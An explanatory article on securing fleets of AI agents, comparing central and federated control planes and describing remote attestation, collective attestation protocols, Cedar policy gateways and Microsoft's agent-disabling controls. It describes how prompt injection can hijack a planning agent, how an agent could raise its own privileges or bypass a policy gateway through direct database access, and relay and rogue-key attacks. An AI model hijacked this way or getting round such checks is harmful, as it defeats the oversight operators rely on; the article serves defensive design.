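# Central control or federated trust for fleets of AI agents, and what attestation across hosts can do

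## How fleets of AI agents are controlled, and what a single point of failure is

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model, usually a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions as well as producing text. It reads a request, calls a tool such as a database query or a payment system, reads the result and chooses the next step. It may repeat this loop many times before a person sees anything. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), by Booth, Fisher and colleagues of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals. Six cyber-security agencies from five countries describe agents similarly in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), and add that some agents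 can start other agents to handle part of a task.

Large organisations now run such programs as fleets. In Verdict's *Controversy arises over differing approaches to agentic orchestration*, Charlotte Dunlap of the analyst firm GlobalData describes companies with hundreds or thousands of agents, built by different teams on different platforms. Most of these companies, she says, cannot see which agents they have, what each is for and what it may do. They need a way to settle these matters and to stop an agent that misbehaves. The services that start, identify, authorise and stop agents are usually called the control plane, and the agents do their own work on the data plane. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* carries both terms over from networking. Choosing between central control and federated trust means deciding who runs the control plane and whether there should be one or several.

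### Two things called the orchestrator

Engineers use "orchestrator" for two different components. One is a language model that plans. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent reads the user's question, plans the research and writes instructions for subagents, typically three to five, which search in parallel and report back. This kind of orchestrator fails by planning badly. Anthropic's early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions, and vague instructions led several subagents to search for the same information.

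The other kind of orchestrator is infrastructure. The orchestration layer in AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration* is ordinary software that does no planning. It runs workflows, checks the format of messages, limits who may start or stop what, and cuts off a failing agent before the failure spreads. Its typical fault is overly broad permissions, and AWS warns of configurations that let anyone with an account start, stop or modify any workflow in that account. Product names don't reliably distinguish the two kinds of orchestrator. According to Verdict, IBM sells watsonx Orchestrate as a control plane, while the "orchestration frameworks" in the same article only coordinate agents.

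The difference between a planning model and a control plane matters because the planning model reads untrusted material. A web page or email can contain a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in data that the agent then follows. If the planning model can also issue credentials, one such document may be enough to give an attacker control of the fleet. If a separate control plane checks each action, a hijacked planner can still waste effort and misuse the permissions its subagents already hold, but it cannot create new ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore advise developers to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. The dispute over central control is about the infrastructure, which is less ambiguously called the "control plane".

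### Keys, signatures and certificates

A control plane uses cryptography to tell agents apart. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two files with the same string. An agent makes a digital signature by signing a message with its private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The check does not reveal who the holder is, so the agent also presents a certificate, a statement signed by a certificate authority (CA) that a given public key belongs to, say, "billing agent 17". A service that accepts the CA's public key can therefore recognise thousands of agents it has never dealt with.

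The convenience carries a risk because anyone who holds the CA's private key can make a valid certificate for any name. This makes the key a trust anchor, meaning a key or service that others trust without further proof. Certificates expire, and a CA can withdraw one early (revocation), but this only takes effect once the services that rely on the certificate are notified.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that every agent have its own keys or certificates. They also recommend that the operator keep a registry of approved agents and refuse any agent or key not listed in it. AWS adds that encrypting the connection protects a message only while it travels, so the recipient of a message that has sat in a queue cannot verify it unless the sender also signed it.

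### Deciding and enforcing

A valid certificate identifies the requester, but the system must still decide whether to grant the request. NIST Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture*, divides this work between a policy decision point and a policy enforcement point. "Zero trust" means that a system never grants access because of where in the network a request comes from. Within the policy decision point, a policy engine applies the organisation's rules to grant, deny or revoke access, and a policy administrator carries out the decision by issuing a credential for the session and ordering the connection opened or shut. The policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource. It forwards requests, opens the connection when the administrator permits it, monitors it, and closes it.

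NIST uses the example of an airport. Passengers pass one security checkpoint and then move freely among the gates, where everyone is treated as trusted. The larger the area behind the checkpoint, the more damage a person who slips through can do, so NIST wants the checkpoint as close to each resource as possible.

That pushes enforcement outwards but leaves open where decisions are made. For a company whose applications and data sit with two cloud providers, NIST proposes an enforcement point at every application and data source, with the policy engine and administrator in either cloud or in a third. Enforcement is then distributed, but decisions are made centrally. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) applies the same split to agents: the platform that coordinates them becomes "the enforcement point, but not the policy authority". The reverse is also possible.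 NIST describes a portal, a single enforcement point in front of a whole collection of resources, and the owners of those resources could each run a decision point behind it. Describing access control only as "distributed" therefore omits the more important fact, which is where decisions are made. A fleet can have an enforcement point on every host and still depend on one machine for all its decisions.

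In a made-up example, a hospital, an insurer and a billing company each run 100 agents on their own hosts. A clerk at the billing company needs to resolve a disputed invoice, and the billing agent working on it asks a hospital agent for the patient's record.

The case is hard by the standards of current official advice. The six agencies tell organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a request for a patient's record is not such a task. Booth and colleagues' first project concentrates on agents inside one enterprise and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources.

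Suppose that the three organisations have agreed on one central authority, which a contractor runs in the cloud. The request then goes as follows.

1. The billing agent signs its request and sends it, with its certificate, to the hospital agent's address.
2. The enforcement point in front of the hospital agent holds the request and forwards the details to the central decision point.
3. The policy engine checks that the certificate is valid and unrevoked, and that the rules let a billing agent read this part of this record for this purpose.
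4. The policy administrator issues a short-lived token, a signed permission good only for this hospital agent.
5. The enforcement point checks the token and lets the request through.

Red Hat's engineers object to how authentication currently works in chains of three parties. The client authenticates to the agent platform, and the platform authenticates separately to another tool or agent, so the client ends up trusting that tool or agent without ever having checked it. In the engineers' design, the identity provider exchanges the original token for one with a narrower scope at each step, and the new token records both the person and the agent acting on that person's behalf.

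### Three ways for the central authority to fail

A single point of failure is a component whose outage or compromise alone defeats the whole system. The contractor's decision point is one because all 300 agents depend on it. In the architecture that NIST describes, no two resources communicate unless the policy engine and administrator approve. "Failure" can mean three different events, and much of the confusion in arguments about central control comes from treating them as one.

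The decision point may be unreachable. NIST's list of causes includes denial-of-service attacks, hijacked network routes, a hosting provider's mistake and overload, and the outage may affect everyone or a single branch office. The enforcement points still have to handle each request. If they refuse everything, the billing query can wait until the afternoon with little harm, but a delay could endanger an emergency patient whose allergies an agent is trying to fetch. If they allow everything, an attacker who wants a record has a good reason to cause an outage.

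The decision point may instead respond promptly but return wrong decisions. Even without an attacker, an administrator who mistypes a role could let every billing agent read psychiatric notes, or stop all agents from reading anything. Spare copies of the decision point don't protect against this, because each copy loads the same bad rule. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables or compromises several supposedly independent components.

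The decision point may also be compromised. An attacker who has the contractor's administrator rights or signing key can issue approvals with valid signatures, and an enforcement point that checks only the signature cannot distinguish them from legitimate ones. A careful attacker will keep the service running normally for everyone else and approve only the few requests they want, so monitoring for downtime will not detect the attack.

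It would be convenient if one remedy served for all three, but measures against outage tend to make compromise worse. Replication is the obvious example. NIST recommends it, with the caveat that it reduces the risk of disruption without removing it. If each copy is out of reach 1% of the time, and the copies fail independently, all five copies of a decision point are out together about once in ten billion moments. But each copy that can approve requests on its own is also a place to break in. If an intruder has a 1% chance of taking any one copy in a year, the chance of losing at least one of five is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. (The numbers are invented, and independence is a generous assumption for the outages, since copies share software and staff.)

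Another way to handle an outage is to keep honouring earlier approvals. Microsoft does this for people who log in through its Azure Active Directory service, now called Entra. If a session expires while the main service is down, a backup service issues a new token, provided that the user passed the required checks when the session began. Microsoft's *Advancing service resilience in Azure Active Directory with its backup authentication service* explains that the backup cannot evaluate sign-in risk or role membership in real time, so someone who lost a role an hour before the outage might keep the access that went with it. Administrators can switch the feature off for a given policy, but an outage may then lock out the users under that policy. Leaving the choice to the customer seems right, because no setting avoids both problems.

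Choosing a token lifetime for an agent fleet involves the same tradeoff. Suppose each of the 300 agents renews its token only when it expires, renewals are spread evenly over time, and enforcement points check only the token. An outage of *d* minutes then cuts off about *d*/*L* of the fleet, where *L* is the token's lifetime in minutes and *d* is smaller than *L*. A 15-minute outage therefore stops about 75 agents if tokens last one hour, but about three if they last 24 hours. However, a thief with a freshly issued token can use it for an hour in the first case and a whole day in the second. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the danger with a customer-support agent that keeps relying on cached approvals after an attacker has taken over one of its components, and so reaches account functions that should have required a fresh check each time.

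The guidance recommends continuous authentication, with central decision points for each action. This prevents agents from acting on outdated approvals and protects against stolen permissions, but it somewhat reduces availability because no agent can act while the decision point is down. The guidance also recommends overlapping layers of security controls to avoid single points of failure. This is sound advice, but extra layers of checking do not provide a second source of approvals.

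### Who approves the request when authority is shared

Under federated trust, several authorities each vouch for their own agents and accept one another's assurances within agreed limits. In the example, the contractor is no longer needed. The billing company's own CA signs the billing agent's certificate. The hospital's decision point checks that signature, confirms that the hospital's agreement with the billing company covers this kind of request, and applies the hospital's rules about the record. NIST recommends a similar arrangement for employees of two organisations who work on a joint project, because separate accounts for each outsider soon become hard to manage. The arrangement works only if the enforcement points on both sides can authenticate members of the federation.

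The insurer has no part in the transaction, so an outage at the insurer does not affect it. An attacker who seizes the billing company's CA can create fake billing agents that the hospital will accept as genuine, but they can see only what the hospital allows billing agents to see. The hospital's decision point is still a single point of failure for the hospital's records, although federation has reduced how much depends on each such point.

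A divided authority makes one decision for the whole fleet but lets no single party make it alone. The three organisations might each hold a signing key, and an approval would count only if two of them had signed. The number of signatures required is called the quorum. If approval takes *k* signatures out of *n*, the system tolerates *n* − *k* unreachable parties and *k* − 1 compromised ones. These two numbers always add up to *n* − 1, so raising the quorum by one lets the system tolerate one more compromised party but one fewer unreachable party. A quorum of two out of three tolerates one of each. Requiring all three signatures protects against two compromised parties, but nothing can be approved while any one of the three is offline.

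Under the two-of-three rule, the insurer and the billing company could together approve the release of a record against the hospital's wishes. But dividing the decision does little to bind the party that controls enforcement. The enforcement point runs on the hospital's own host, so the hospital could ignore that approval or release the record with no approval at all.

Under any of these arrangements, the certificate ties the request to a key and a name but doesn't show the hospital what program is using the key. An intruder on the billing company's host could run altered software under billing agent 17's genuine identity and pass every check described so far. To detect that, the hospital needs remote attestation, in which one machine gives another signed evidence of the software and configuration it runs.

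## How remote attestation works, on one host and on many

The billing company may also want such evidence before it sends the hospital a patient's payment history. The procedure is the same in either direction and is easiest to follow inside one organisation. Suppose the hospital runs a credential service that signs certificates for its own agents, but only if the agent's host runs approved software.

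### One attestation on the hospital's host

A computer starts in stages. Code built in at the factory starts a bootloader, the bootloader starts the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts the agent software. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it, and engineers call this hash a measurement. The bootloader measures the kernel before it runs because an altered kernel could report a false hash of itself once running. No earlier stage can measure the factory code, so somebody, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls such components "roots of trust". It sets out the vocabulary that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) uses for attestation.

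The measurements need a place where later software cannot rewrite them. Many computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip whose registers software cannot set directly. Software can only ask the chip to extend a register with a new measurement:

new = H(old || measurement)

Here H is a hash function and || joins two strings end to end. Each register that records the boot starts at a fixed value, usually all zeros, when the machine is switched on. After the machine measures the bootloader *b*, the kernel *k* and the agent software *a*, such a register holds H(H(H(0 || *b*) || *k*) || *a*). If an intruder has replaced the agent software, the register ends at some other value *r*. To hide the change, the intruder would need an *x* for which H(*r* || *x*) equals the approved value, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. Restarting the machine resets the register,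 but the machine then measures the software again as it boots.

Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM chip relies on another component to collect measurements and send them to it. If the kernel never measures the agent software, the record will not include the agent.

The verifier, the program that judges the host, now sends it a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. Without the nonce, a host that an intruder altered on Tuesday could resend a report saved on Monday, when the host was clean. The chip signs the register values and the nonce together, using a private key that is designed never to leave the chip. Without that key, neither the host's software nor anyone on the network can forge a report, though attackers have extracted such keys from some hardware.

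A nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements it covers may be old. If the machine last started a month ago, the kernel's hash may be a month old, and an intruder who has taken over a running program since then may have left every measurement unchanged.

The verifier first checks the signature and the nonce. Because the register combines all the measurements into one string, the host also sends a log that lists each one separately. The verifier recomputes the register from the log, and if the log is false, the result won't match the signed value. The verifier then compares the measurements with its reference values, the hashes of approved software. This comparison catches altered software, as well as genuine software that is out of date and has a known vulnerability. The verifier can accept any of a set of values, so the hospital can approve two versions while it rolls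 out an update.

The hospital's verifier also needs a list of the keys that belong to the hospital's own machines, because a healthy report from the right make of chip doesn't show who owns the machine. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to allow only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from one manufacturer.

The last step is to release the credential. The approved software on the host generates a key pair for the agent and has the chip sign the hash of the public key along with the nonce. If the report passes, the credential service signs a certificate for that public key. An intruder who copies the agent's software to a server outside the hospital gets no certificate, and neither does an altered host inside it. Services that don't support attestation can still rely on the result by checking the certificate. However, an intruder who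 takes over the host after the check can use the certificate until it expires or the hospital revokes it, so choosing its lifetime involves the same tradeoff as for an access token.

### Who judges the report, and who carries it

The IETF architecture separates three roles that the hospital's procedure has so far combined. The attester is the host that produces the signed report, which the architecture calls evidence. The verifier judges the evidence and issues a signed attestation result. The relying party, here the credential service, reads the result and decides what to do. The verifier and the relying party each apply their own policy, so the credential service may accept a result for an agent that books appointments but reject the same result for one that reads psychiatric notes. The verifier relies on an endorser, usually the chip's manufacturer, who vouches that the chip measures and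 signs properly, and on a reference value provider, often the software's publisher.

One of Birkholz and colleagues' motivating cases is a healthcare system that sends records only to machines known to be in a good state. For the billing agent's request, the billing company's host is the attester and the hospital is the relying party. The evidence can reach a verifier by two routes.

In the passport model, the billing host sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back a signed result, which it keeps and can show to both the hospital and the insurer. The result remains usable until it expires, even if the verifier goes offline. In the background-check model, the billing host sends its evidence to the hospital, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the answer. The hospital gets a fresh judgement each time, but no new check can finish while the verifier is unreachable. The evidence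 also passes through the hospital, and because it describes the host's firmware and software in detail, it could show an attacker which vulnerable versions the host runs.

Caching a result adds to the age of the evidence behind it. If the verifier accepts evidence up to 5 minutes old and the hospital accepts results up to 60 minutes old, the hospital may release a record to a host whose last report is 65 minutes old, plus any error between the clocks. Nonces remove the need for synchronised clocks but require an extra round of messages. In a third method, a distributor broadcasts a new identifier at intervals, and every report must include it. The verifier no longer has to remember a nonce for each host, but the method adds another shared service. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can tamper with the identifiers could hold all participants in one period, "effectively freezing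 time".

Suppose that the hospital, the insurer and the billing company all accept results from one verifier, which the contractor runs. Each needs only that verifier's public key. Birkholz and colleagues present this as a convenience, because the relying party then has to trust one entity instead of dealing with many. It also makes the verifier a central authority that can fail in the same three ways as the contractor's decision point: through an outage, a wrong reference value or a stolen signing key. A fleet that adopts attestation with a shared verifier therefore has a second central authority, in addition to the one that signs certificates.

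The architecture offers two ways to reduce this dependence. A relying party can require the verifier to attest to it first, which would expose altered verifier software but would expose a bad policy only if the report covered the policy too. Or the relying party can run the verifier itself, even on the same machine. The hospital then depends on nobody else's judgement, but it has to collect the manufacturers' keys and maintain reference values for software that other companies write and update.

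### A common format for the result

Evidence formats differ between chips, so a hospital that dealt with four kinds of hardware would have to parse four formats. The verifier can translate the evidence into attestation results that share one format. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines a common container. The IETF published it in April 2025 as RFC 9711, a Proposed Standard.

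An Entity Attestation Token is a set of claims about a device or a piece of software that the receiver can authenticate. A claim is a name with a value, such as the nonce, the hardware model, a measurement, or whether debugging functions are switched on. Lundblade and colleagues build the token on two existing formats, the JSON Web Token, which is text, and the CBOR Web Token, a compact binary equivalent for small devices. Many web services already use JSON Web Tokens for logins, so an enforcement point may be able to read an attestation token with its existing code. Reusing that code would save money and improve security, since every additional parser gives an attacker more code to exploit.

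A common format specifies how to write a claim but doesn't establish how trustworthy the claim is. A token can come from a chip that resists physical tampering or from an ordinary process that the operating system isolates from others, and the relying party has to account for the difference in its policy.

### What each kind of hardware measures

A TPM records which software a machine started but doesn't protect that software while it runs, so the host's administrator can still read the agent's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine and can also attest to what it runs. A whole virtual machine shielded this way is called a confidential virtual machine. This matters to cloud customers because the cloud operator controls the hypervisor, the software that runs many customers' virtual machines on one computer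 and could otherwise read the memory of all of them.

The products differ in how much software the attestation report covers and in which parties the customer no longer has to trust. The table omits attackers with physical access to the machine.

| Hardware | What the report measures | Excluded from trust | Still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Platform Module | Firmware, bootloader, kernel, and any later files that software feeds to the chip | Nobody while the machine runs, though changes to the boot software become visible | The TPM's maker, the operating system, the host's administrator |
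| Intel SGX | The code and starting data of one enclave (a shielded part of a program), and the key of its publisher | Operating system, hypervisor, cloud operator | Intel, the enclave's own code |
| Intel TDX | The starting contents of a virtual machine, plus registers that the machine extends as it boots | Hypervisor, cloud operator, other virtual machines | Intel, everything inside the virtual machine |
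| AMD SEV-SNP | The starting contents of a virtual machine | Hypervisor, cloud operator, other virtual machines | AMD, everything inside the virtual machine |
| Confidential GPU, such as Nvidia's H100 | The GPU's firmware and settings | Hypervisor, cloud operator | The GPU's maker, and the confidential virtual machine that uses the GPU |

SGX requires the customer to trust the least code, but a developer has to fit the program into an enclave. An agent usually comes with an interpreter, dozens of libraries and a network stack. This is one reason to prefer a confidential virtual machine, where the agent can run almost unchanged, but the customer then has to trust an entire guest operating system.

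The "starting contents" may also leave out the kernel and the agent. A virtual machine under SEV-SNP often starts with only its firmware in memory, and the firmware then loads the kernel and the agent from disk. The launch measurement covers these later stages only if the firmware checks them against hashes that were part of the launch, or if the virtual machine keeps its own TPM-style record in software. TDX provides registers for recording later stages, but the software inside the virtual machine still has to extend them.

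When the organisation runs the language model on rented hardware, the GPU needs attestation too. The confidential virtual machine checks the GPU's report before sending the GPU any data, and encrypts what passes between them. Data centres already use a protocol called SPDM to verify the identity and firmware of such devices. According to *Secure and Scalable Device Attestation Protocol with Aggregate Signature* (2025), SPDM has trouble scaling because peripheral devices have few resources to spare for it. The GPU's report does not identify the model, so software in the virtual machine has to measure the model file, or the model's owner can encrypt the file and release the key only to a host that passes attestation. Birkholz and colleagues describe the encryption approach for manufacturers who want to keep their models secret.

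### Two hosts that check each other

Mutual attestation is the same procedure run once in each direction. Evidence may contain details that a host should not reveal to an untrusted party, so each host could reasonably wait for the other's evidence before sending its own. Birkholz and colleagues conclude that the exchange cannot begin unless one side's evidence is safe to share with an untrusted party.

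A relay attack can succeed even when both checks are run properly. Suppose the billing company has two hosts, A and B, and an intruder has altered A but not B. The hospital opens an encrypted channel to A and sends a nonce. A passes the nonce to B and requests a report. B's report is genuine and fresh, and it matches the reference values. A forwards it to the hospital. Every check described so far succeeds, so the hospital sends the patient's record to the altered machine.

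The remedy is to bind the report to the channel. Each host generates the key for its encrypted connections itself, and the approved software puts only the hash of that public key into the signed report. The hospital compares the hash with the key used by the host it is connected to. B's report contains the hash of B's key, which A cannot use for its connection because it does not have the private half. A also cannot get B to report on a key that A supplies, because B's software reports only on the key B generated. The protection therefore depends on B keeping its private key secret. A host can place the report in an extension of the certificate it presents when the connection opens, so the hospital receives the key and the report together. Birkholz and colleagues state the general requirement that a verifier must not accept claims from a different environment than the one it is judging.

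Mutual checks raise another difficulty if developers write the approved hashes into the programs themselves. Program A would have to contain the hash of program B, which would have to contain the hash of program A. Changing either hash changes the other, and no pair of values satisfies both. A third party could sign a list of approved programs instead, but that would bring back a central authority.

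*Secure Distributed Applications the Decent Way* (Zheng and Arden, 2021) shows how programs in SGX enclaves can do without that party. Each enclave obtains an attestation of itself and places it in a certificate for its own public key, called a self-attestation certificate. Any other enclave can check the certificate later without starting a new attestation. The programs load their lists of acceptable peers when they start, so the lists don't affect their hashes, and the certificates show which list each program loaded. A program deals only with peers whose lists are compatible with its own, because data may travel beyond the first peer. The hospital's agent could trust the billing agent's code and still object to a third program that the billing agent accepts.

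Zheng and Arden used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols, to check that outsiders could neither read nor forge the application's data. The design needs no trusted third party apart from the hardware's manufacturer. That suits a federation, though everyone has to use compatible hardware and agree on the lists.

### Many hosts in a tree

Checking hosts one at a time puts all the work on the verifier. Researchers who study swarms (large networks of small devices such as sensors and robots) have tried to spread that work across the devices, an approach they call collective attestation. Their protocols are the most developed way for a large group of machines to attest to its own state, though they weren't designed for AI agents and some of their assumptions fit servers badly.

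In *SEDA*, Asokan, Brasser and colleagues (2015) presented what they believed was the first such scheme. An operator installs approved software on every device and signs a certificate for the software's hash. When two devices become neighbours, they exchange certificates, agree on a shared secret key and store each other's approved hash.

1. The verifier sends a nonce to any one device, which becomes the root of a tree.
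2. The root passes the request to its neighbours, they pass it to theirs, and each device treats the first neighbour that contacted it as its parent.
3. Each device sends its parent a measurement of its software and two totals: how many devices below it passed, and how many devices below it took part.
4. The parent compares the measurement with the hash it stored, adds the child's totals to its own and reports upwards.
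5. The root signs the final totals, the nonce and its own measurement, and sends them to the verifier.

In a swarm of eight devices, the verifier accepts only if the root passes and reports that seven others took part and all seven passed. A session identifier prevents any device from being counted twice. If one device at the edge of the tree runs altered software, the number that passed falls to six. The basic protocol doesn't reveal which device failed, but an extension appends the identifiers of failed devices.

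The parent checks a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the shared key can compute. Asokan and colleagues chose these tags for speed, so only the root produces a digital signature. On the slower of their two test designs, which ran at 8 MHz, they report 48 milliseconds for one tag and nearly 57 seconds for one signature.

They then simulated swarms of 10 to 1,000,000 devices, using measured or estimated times for cryptography and an average delay of 20 milliseconds per link. In tree-shaped networks, the running time grew with the logarithm of the number of devices, because devices at the same depth work in parallel. A binary tree of a million devices is about 20 levels deep. In chains and stars, the time grew in proportion to the number of devices. The simulations modeled only the protocol's timing and were not checked against a real network of that size.

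For very large swarms, Asokan and colleagues also suggest testing a random sample. Above 100,000 devices, testing about 9% of them would give 95% confidence with an interval of 1%. This works well for estimating what share of a swarm is unhealthy, but a 9% sample misses a single altered device 91% of the time. Checking every host therefore seems necessary for a fleet of agents in which one hijacked host can request patients' records.

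SEDA assumes an adversary who can alter the software of any device and read or change any message, but who cannot physically tamper with a device. It also excludes denial-of-service attacks. Ruling out physical tampering matters because parent and child share keys, so a tag that both can compute does not prove to anyone else which of them made it. An attacker who extracts the keys of one device can therefore forge the result for that device and every device below it. In a full binary tree of 1,023 devices, that means one result if the device is at the edge and 511 if it is just below the root. Asokan and colleagues propose that each device also report to its grandparent, which protects against one such theft as long as the attacker does not hold the keys of two neighbours.

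### Signatures that anyone can combine

*SANA* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2016) removed the need to trust the intermediate machines, called aggregators. Each attested device signs its own report, and the aggregators only combine the signatures. An algebraic property keeps the combined signature short.

Device *i* has a secret number *xᵢ* and the public key *g*^*xᵢ*, where *g* is a fixed element of a mathematical group. It signs a message *M* by computing H(*M*)^*xᵢ*, where H turns the message into a group element. If *n* devices sign the same message, an aggregator multiplies the signatures and gets

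*s* = H(*M*)^(*x₁* + … + *xₙ*)

Anyone can also multiply the public keys, which gives *P* = *g*^(*x₁* + … + *xₙ*). A function called a pairing, written *e*, lets the verifier compare the two sums in the exponents without learning any of the secrets. It accepts if

*e*(*s*, *g*) = *e*(H(*M*), *P*)

The check is one equation, whether ten devices signed or a million. The message *M* contains the hash of the approved configurations and the verifier's nonce, so the signature is a fresh statement that all the devices run approved software. An aggregator can make the check fail by dropping a signature, but it cannot forge one.

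A device running unapproved software signs its actual measurement instead of the approved one. The aggregators attach its public key and measurement to the combined signature, so the verifier learns which device failed and what it was running. The result is 32 bytes long if every device passes. If ten devices run the same altered software, it grows to 372 bytes, according to Ambrosin and colleagues' formula. The verifier's work also depends on how many devices fail, and hardly at all on how many pass.

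Ambrosin and colleagues report that attesting a simulated network of 1,000,000 devices took 2.5 seconds. They assume a stronger adversary than SEDA's, one that can physically tamper with every aggregator and extract its keys. Attested devices still need protected hardware, but an attacker who breaks into one device's hardware can lie only about that device. SEDA was faster when all the devices were small and slow, but the gap shrank to as little as 1.5 seconds with a more realistic mix of aggregators that included small cloud servers. To keep strangers from exhausting the devices with requests, the network's owner issues each verifier a signed token, and devices ignore requests without one.

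Combining public keys makes a rogue key attack possible. Suppose an honest device has public key *P₁* and an attacker registers the key *g*^*y* / *P₁*. The product of the two keys is *g*^*y*, so the attacker, who knows *y*, can produce a combined signature that appears to come from both. SANA prevents this by having a trusted party generate the keys, or by requiring each device to prove that it knows its secret number.

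The original paper includes a proof sketch of SANA's security. Nine years later Hofmeier, Raguso and colleagues (2025), in *One For All*, modelled SANA in Tamarin, another tool that searches for attacks automatically, and found that the protocol relied on assumptions its designers had not written down. Without those assumptions, an attacker can, for example, use the exchange in which a verifier requests its token to obtain signatures on a false token and on false attestation responses. With an additional assumption, they proved in Tamarin that the security property holds. The fault is repairable, but an organisation that followed the original description exactly could have built a vulnerable system. Anyone who adapts such a protocol for agent hosts would benefit from checking the adapted version with a tool like Tamarin.

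Two differences between swarms and servers affect how much of this carries over. *PADS* (2018) points out that both protocols need every device to stay connected throughout the run. Hosts inside one data centre can usually do this, but it is harder across three organisations whose networks fail separately. Servers also have much less need for lightweight cryptography. Ambrosin and colleagues estimate that creating one of their signatures takes about 2.2 seconds on a small embedded device and 8 milliseconds on a small cloud server, so agent hosts can sign individually and have little reason to accept SEDA's weaker protection.

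In both protocols, the devices share the work of collecting reports, but a central authority decides what counts as approved. In SEDA, one operator certifies all the software, and in SANA, one owner lists the approved configurations and issues the tokens.

### How many checks a fleet needs

Suppose each of *n* hosts has to prove its state once. With one verifier, the fleet needs *n* reports. If every host checks every other host directly, the fleet needs *n*(*n* − 1) checks, because A's check of B and B's check of A are separate. A tree has *n* − 1 links connecting the hosts, plus one from the root to the verifier.

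| Hosts | One verifier | Full mutual attestation | Links in a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 30 | 30 | 870 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 999 |

These figures count reports or links, each of which takes at least a request and a reply. The tree's advantage is that it spreads out the work and the verifier receives one message at the end. Its total is not meaningfully lower than the single verifier's.

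Full mutual attestation takes many checks in total, but they are divided among the hosts. If 1,000 hosts repeat all the checks every hour, each one checks 999 others, or about one every 3.6 seconds, which a server can manage. Keeping the reference values current is probably harder. When the billing company updates its agent software, every host that checks it directly needs the new hash before the update goes live, because a host with only the old hash will reject a healthy machine. With one verifier, only that verifier's list has to be updated.

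Few fleets need every host to check every other host. A billing agent may use the hospital's record service every day and never contact the hospital's scheduling agents. If the three organisations have ten hosts each, each organisation could run a verifier for its own hosts, and the three verifiers could attest to one another. That takes 30 reports within the organisations and 6 checks between them, for a total of 36, compared with 870 if every host checked every other. As with separate certificate authorities, an attacker who captures one organisation's verifier can lie only about that organisation's hosts.

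## The case for one central authority

A fleet with one verifier has only one list of reference values to keep current. Supporters of central control make the same point about permissions, stop orders, logs and monitoring. They usually mean one authority inside one organisation, such as a hospital governing its own 100 agents. Several of them sell the central service, so their product claims need more checking than their reasoning does.

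### One set of rules, outside the agents

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* assumes that the language model inside an agent should not be trusted, because it may propose a harmful action on its own or because of a prompt injection. But the model only produces text, which ordinary software has to turn into a tool call. AWS therefore routes tool calls through a gateway, which refuses every call unless a rule permits it.

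AWS also argues against putting the check elsewhere. Prompt injection can override instructions in the model's prompt. A workflow fixed in advance removes most of the reason for using a language model, and people asked to approve every step tire and approve too readily. Checks inside each tool's code are sturdier, but they scatter the rules across many programs, which makes the rules hard to audit. Of these objections, only the one about scattered rules supports centralisation. The others support putting the check outside the model, which a federated system could also do.

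Central control also lets security and compliance teams set the rules for tools themselves, without modifying any agent's code, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

A central authority can also use software to check its rules against one another. AgentCore's rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language. AWS designed Cedar without loops or stored state so that a program can translate a policy into a mathematical formula and analyse it. In one of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, while another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The permission never takes effect because prohibitions override permissions in Cedar. A team that could see only one of the two rules could not find the conflict.

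The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In an AWS example, an administrator adds a condition to a rule barring bulk discounts on limited-edition products, so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 units. The tool reports that the new version is more permissive, even though the longer rule looks stricter, because an order for 73 units that the old version refused now goes through. If a hospital administrator mistakenly opened psychiatric notes to every billing agent, the same comparison would flag the wider access, but somebody would still have to recognise it as a mistake.

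All of this covers only the calls that pass through the gateway. The gateway is a checkpoint that "the LLM can't circumvent", as AWS puts it, only if the operator closes every other route. An agent whose host can connect directly to the patient database can bypass the gateway.

### One place to stop agents

AgentCore's policy service centrally controls what agents may do with tools, and Microsoft Entra Agent ID centrally manages agents' identities. Each agent in Entra gets its identity from a template called a blueprint, and it needs a token from Entra before it can use the resources that Entra protects. An administrator can therefore stop agents from using those resources by refusing them tokens.

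Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes how to disable one agent, every agent created from a given blueprint, or every agent identity in a tenant (an organisation's own directory in Microsoft's cloud). In Microsoft's example, a company creates separate sales assistants for large enterprises, smaller businesses and startups from one blueprint, so the administrator can disable them all, or withdraw a permission from them all, at once. A hospital that discovered a flaw in its appointment agents could likewise disable those and leave the rest running, whereas if each ward ran its own authority, somebody would have to contact every ward.

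Stopping all agents requires three policies, which block agents that log in as themselves, agents that log in through user accounts, and people who log in to agents. Microsoft recommends running the policies in report-only mode first, because some of its own products depend on agent identities and may fail without a clear error.

The hold also misses some agents. Earlier versions of Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry may have registered agents as ordinary applications, which a block on agent identities does not affect. Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities might push teams to build new agents this way, making them harder to distinguish from other software. A central authority can stop only the agents it knows about, and strict controls give teams a reason to hide agents from it.

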